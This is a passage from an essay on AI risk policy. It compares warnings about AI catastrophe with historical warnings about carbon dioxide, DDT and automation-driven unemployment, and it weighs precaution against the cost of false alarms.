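Even a perfect record of AI capability would not measure danger. Keeling's record had the same limitation, because it showed how much carbon dioxide was in the air but not how much the world would warm. Scientists estimated climate sensitivity to connect the two. There is no agreed equivalent for converting a longer AI time horizon into a probability of catastrophe.

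The lack of such a measurement probably makes agreement harder. It may have little effect on action, since American governments set no limit on carbon dioxide for more than four decades even though the Mauna Loa record was almost undisputed from the start.

### The warnings nobody remembers

Carson and the 1965 panel are famous partly because events supported their warnings. The Cambridge University Press chapter *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* lists DDT, acid rain, the ozone hole and Chernobyl as disasters that changed how people govern technology. All of these dangers were real, and anyone who learns from a list without false alarms will conclude that governments should heed warnings sooner.

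Fear that machines will cause mass unemployment is a well-documented false alarm. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* traces it to the Luddites of the early nineteenth century and uses it to argue that exaggerated fear leads to bad policy. One version reached Johnson between the two PSAC reports. In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling sent him *The Triple Revolution*, a memorandum warning that automated machines would need less and less human labour. It asked him to guarantee every American an income. The government appointed a commission to study automation, and in 1966 the commission rejected the idea that machines were about to make work scarce. Unemployment fell from 5.2 percent in 1964 to 3.5 percent in 1969. (This does not settle whether AI will destroy jobs, because a warning can be wrong about one machine and right about a later one.)

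Johnson's government therefore responded to the two warnings in much the same way, by studying the problem without imposing limits. That was right for automation but, in the long run, too weak for carbon dioxide. Both warnings came from eminent people, so nobody in 1965 could have used eminence to tell which needed a stronger response. The carbon dioxide panel had better evidence, since it had measured the rise in the gas and could explain how it would warm the air.

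Hindsight also makes remembered warnings look better than they were. Munteanu's account of DDT's effects and Carson's warnings includes the thinning of birds' eggshells, but researchers established that effect only after Carson had died. Some later accounts of the 1965 report likewise make it sound more certain than it was. Today's disputed AI forecasts will look weak compared with these later accounts, although the original warnings were uncertain too.

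The objection is strongest against the claim that AI warnings must be true because earlier warnings were, and weaker against acting on a danger that is merely possible. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. On that principle, a government can reasonably prepare for several disasters that never come. But this does not settle how much to spend, and guaranteeing every American an income in 1964 would have been a very expensive precaution against a shortage of work that did not arrive.
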